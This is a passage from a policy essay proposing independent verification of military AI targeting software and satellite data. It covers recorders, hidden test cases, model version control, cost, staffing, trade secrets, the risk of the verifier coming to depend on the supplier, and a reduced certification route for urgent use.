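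The Space Force has begun to add suppliers to the relay layer. In August 2026 it gave Space Data Network contracts to five satellite manufacturers to diversify the network, according to Holmes (2026) in *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*. A month later, Pearl (2026) argued in *The Future of the Space Data Network* that the service should build quickly but protect competition through open standards and several vendors.

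Adding compatibility later is expensive. Some important Space Force satellites cannot yet communicate with each other, and the service is considering 12 or 13 more satellites to translate between SpaceX's network and others, at a cost of roughly $1 billion, Newsroom America reports, citing Breaking Defense. These satellites would be good places for government recorders, since every report that moved between networks would pass through one, but a time or position in a report could also change there.

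Hegseth's January memo also supports open interfaces, ordering managers to publish enough documentation for other companies to connect their products without the main contractor's help. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) found that programmes often cited short-term cost as an obstacle to designs with replaceable parts, but that the Pentagon had not analysed whether the long-term savings would outweigh that cost.

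Wei and Shu (2026) make the fullest case for replaceable models in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They would put commercial models behind a state-owned software layer that chooses which model handles a task, logs every prompt and answer, controls versions, and requires human approval before any action. A military could then reject an update or go back to an older version, even if the supplier preferred the new one. Wei and Shu have not built or tested the system. In Maven, Palantir's platform does much of what they want the state's layer to do, so adopting their design would mean either replacing part of Maven or giving the government control of that part.

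For verification, the government should first take custody of the data. This is probably cheaper than a second constellation, and it improves the evidence the other remedies produce. If two constellations disagree, an operator can see that something is wrong, and with stored data from both, the verifier can find out which one was right and why. A second constellation should come next because it supplies ground truth every day. Replaceable models matter more for bargaining power and continuity of service than for accuracy.

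### Delay in war

The most serious objection is that people die when testing keeps a better weapon from soldiers. In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" and directs the AI office to have new models in service within 30 days of public release.

Much of the arrangement causes no delay, because recorders copy data while the system runs and replays happen afterwards. Courtney found that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software on their networks, so that delay could be reduced before anyone cuts accuracy tests. Programmes often blame their delays on faults found in testing, but GAO, which called testing the "canary in the coal mine" in December 2025, traced many of these delays to unrealistic plans that the tests exposed. GAO's findings come from large weapons programmes, which take an average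 of 12 years to deliver anything, so they are weaker evidence about a language model that changes every month.

Whether to release a new model immediately depends on how often new versions are worse. Suppose the current model mislabels 20 aircraft in 1,000 and new versions normally mislabel 10, but some have a fault that makes them mislabel 150. If one new version in ten has the fault, immediate release produces an average of 24 errors per 1,000, which is worse than keeping the old model. If one in twenty has it, the average is 17, and immediate release is better. The break-even point is about 7%. Nobody has published how often new versions of targeting software have such faults, so neither Hegseth nor his critics can show that they are right.

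Rerunning 299 stored cases would help in both situations and should take hours at most. If the stored cases include the inputs that trigger the fault, a faulty version like this one would make about 45 errors, compared with about three for a good one. A full trial with operators takes much longer and often won't fit into 30 days. Keeping the previous version in service until the trial ends leaves operators with the worse system whenever the new version is better.

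### Cost and people

Nobody has published a cost for an arrangement like this, and Courtney concedes that his framework lacks one. At the roughly 3% that NASA spent on checking the Shuttle's software, verification for SpaceX's two satellite agreements, worth $6.45 billion, would cost about $190 million over several years. That is probably too high for the software checks, since much of the money will pay for satellites, but it leaves out the recorders, the storage and the test flights. Even so, the Space Force could pay for the verifier several times over with the roughly $1 billion it may spend on translator satellites.

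Cleared experts are scarcer than money. The operational test office has had few posts for space systems since the cuts, and SpaceX can offer better pay to anyone who understands both radar processing and AI. Automating the replays and stored cases would save some of the experts' time, as would ending duplicate work. According to Courtney, when one service certifies a model, other services don't formally recognize the result, and their testers start again. The verifier's result could count for every service that uses the same version under the same conditions.

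If there still aren't enough people, the verifier should check fewer functions, as NASA does, because checking one thoroughly is more useful than approving many superficially. It could begin with those that put objects on a target list and leave checks of logistics and office work to the services.

### Trade secrets and attackers

Suppliers have legitimate secrets, including a model's parameters and the design of a radar. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that they may also cite trade secrets to avoid audits that would expose a product's limits. The arrangement can separate legitimate secrecy from evasion fairly well, because routine checks need only inputs, outputs, times and version numbers. Disclosing a company's error rate might embarrass it, but would not help a rival build a better satellite. Wei and Shu's design likewise lets the state test and replace a model without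 seeing inside it.

When a fault remains unexplained, the verifier would need more access, up to the training data and the model itself. It could examine them on sealed government computers, and its staff could agree not to work for a competitor for some years. These safeguards would protect suppliers less than refusing access would, and some suppliers may raise their prices or decline to bid.

An enemy who obtained the archive of raw data, faults and hidden tests would learn where the satellites see poorly and which aircraft the software gets wrong. The verifier could limit the damage by deleting ordinary data after some months and storing the tests separately from the logs. Recorders should be able to copy from the live system but never write to it. An enemy might also stage false tracks to make the verifier halt a function during a battle, so a halt should require two people, and operators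 should practise with the fallback beforehand. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. The supplier already holds much of the same data, though, so attackers already have one target and the government's archive would add a second.

### Verifiers who come to depend on the supplier

A verifier can lose its independence without anyone intending it. Its staff may learn the system in the supplier's training courses, use the supplier's simulator because it is the best available, and hope for a job there later. After five years they may share most of the assumptions of the supplier's engineers, including the wrong ones.

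Rotating staff and building a separate simulator would help, but Congress would still need a way to tell how well the verifier worked. The inspector general could plant faults in the recorded data, such as late reports or outdated site records, without telling the verifier. If the verifier found 15 out of 20, Congress would have a rough estimate of its detection rate, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Engineers already inject faults to test whether systems survive failures, and Buscemi and colleagues include controlled fault injection among their checks for civilian AI. The inspector general should also give a small share of the verifier's cases to a separate team each year and compare the results.

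### A reduced version for urgent use

Courtney suggests matching the speed of certification to the risk. Low-risk tools such as office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, and aids for logistics or intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review. Targeting software would go through the full process, however urgent the need. Without a fast route, commanders would probably bypass the rule in a war, and their informal exceptions would leave no record. Courtney would also have the head of the Pentagon's AI office chair the certification board, which would conflict with the role table because that office develops and promotes some of the models.

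The version below is for targeting software that a commander needs within days. The time limits are judgments and would need adjusting after experience.

| Part | Full arrangement | Urgent version |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at each boundary | From the first day | The same |
| Hidden tests | At least 299 cases for each important condition | 299 cases from the expected conditions, within 72 hours |
| Trial with operators | Before use | Within 90 days, while the software is in use |
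| Ground truth | Regular comparison with other sensors | One independent source for every target before a strike |
| Retests | Stored cases after every update, and a full trial for a new model | Stored cases only |
| Power to halt | Only the authorizing official can lift a halt | A commander can override a halt for 72 hours, in writing |
| Reports to Congress | Regular | Within seven days of approval and of each override |

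The copies stay in full because nobody can recreate a report that went unrecorded in the first week of a war, whereas the verifier can run a postponed test three months later. The supplier still may not choose the trials, since drawing 299 cases at random takes no longer than selecting them another way.

Requiring an independent source compensates for the missing trial. The source might be a second satellite image or a radar that the supplier does not own, and checking it would slow each strike slightly instead of holding back the whole system. This check would not have been enough in Minab if the reviewer had confirmed only that the building was still standing, so the second source has to confirm what the target is as well as where it is.

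Approval would lapse after 90 days unless the authorizing official renewed it, and a second renewal would need a congressional hearing, closed if necessary. Without these limits, a programme could stay on the urgent route for years and never reach the trial with operators.
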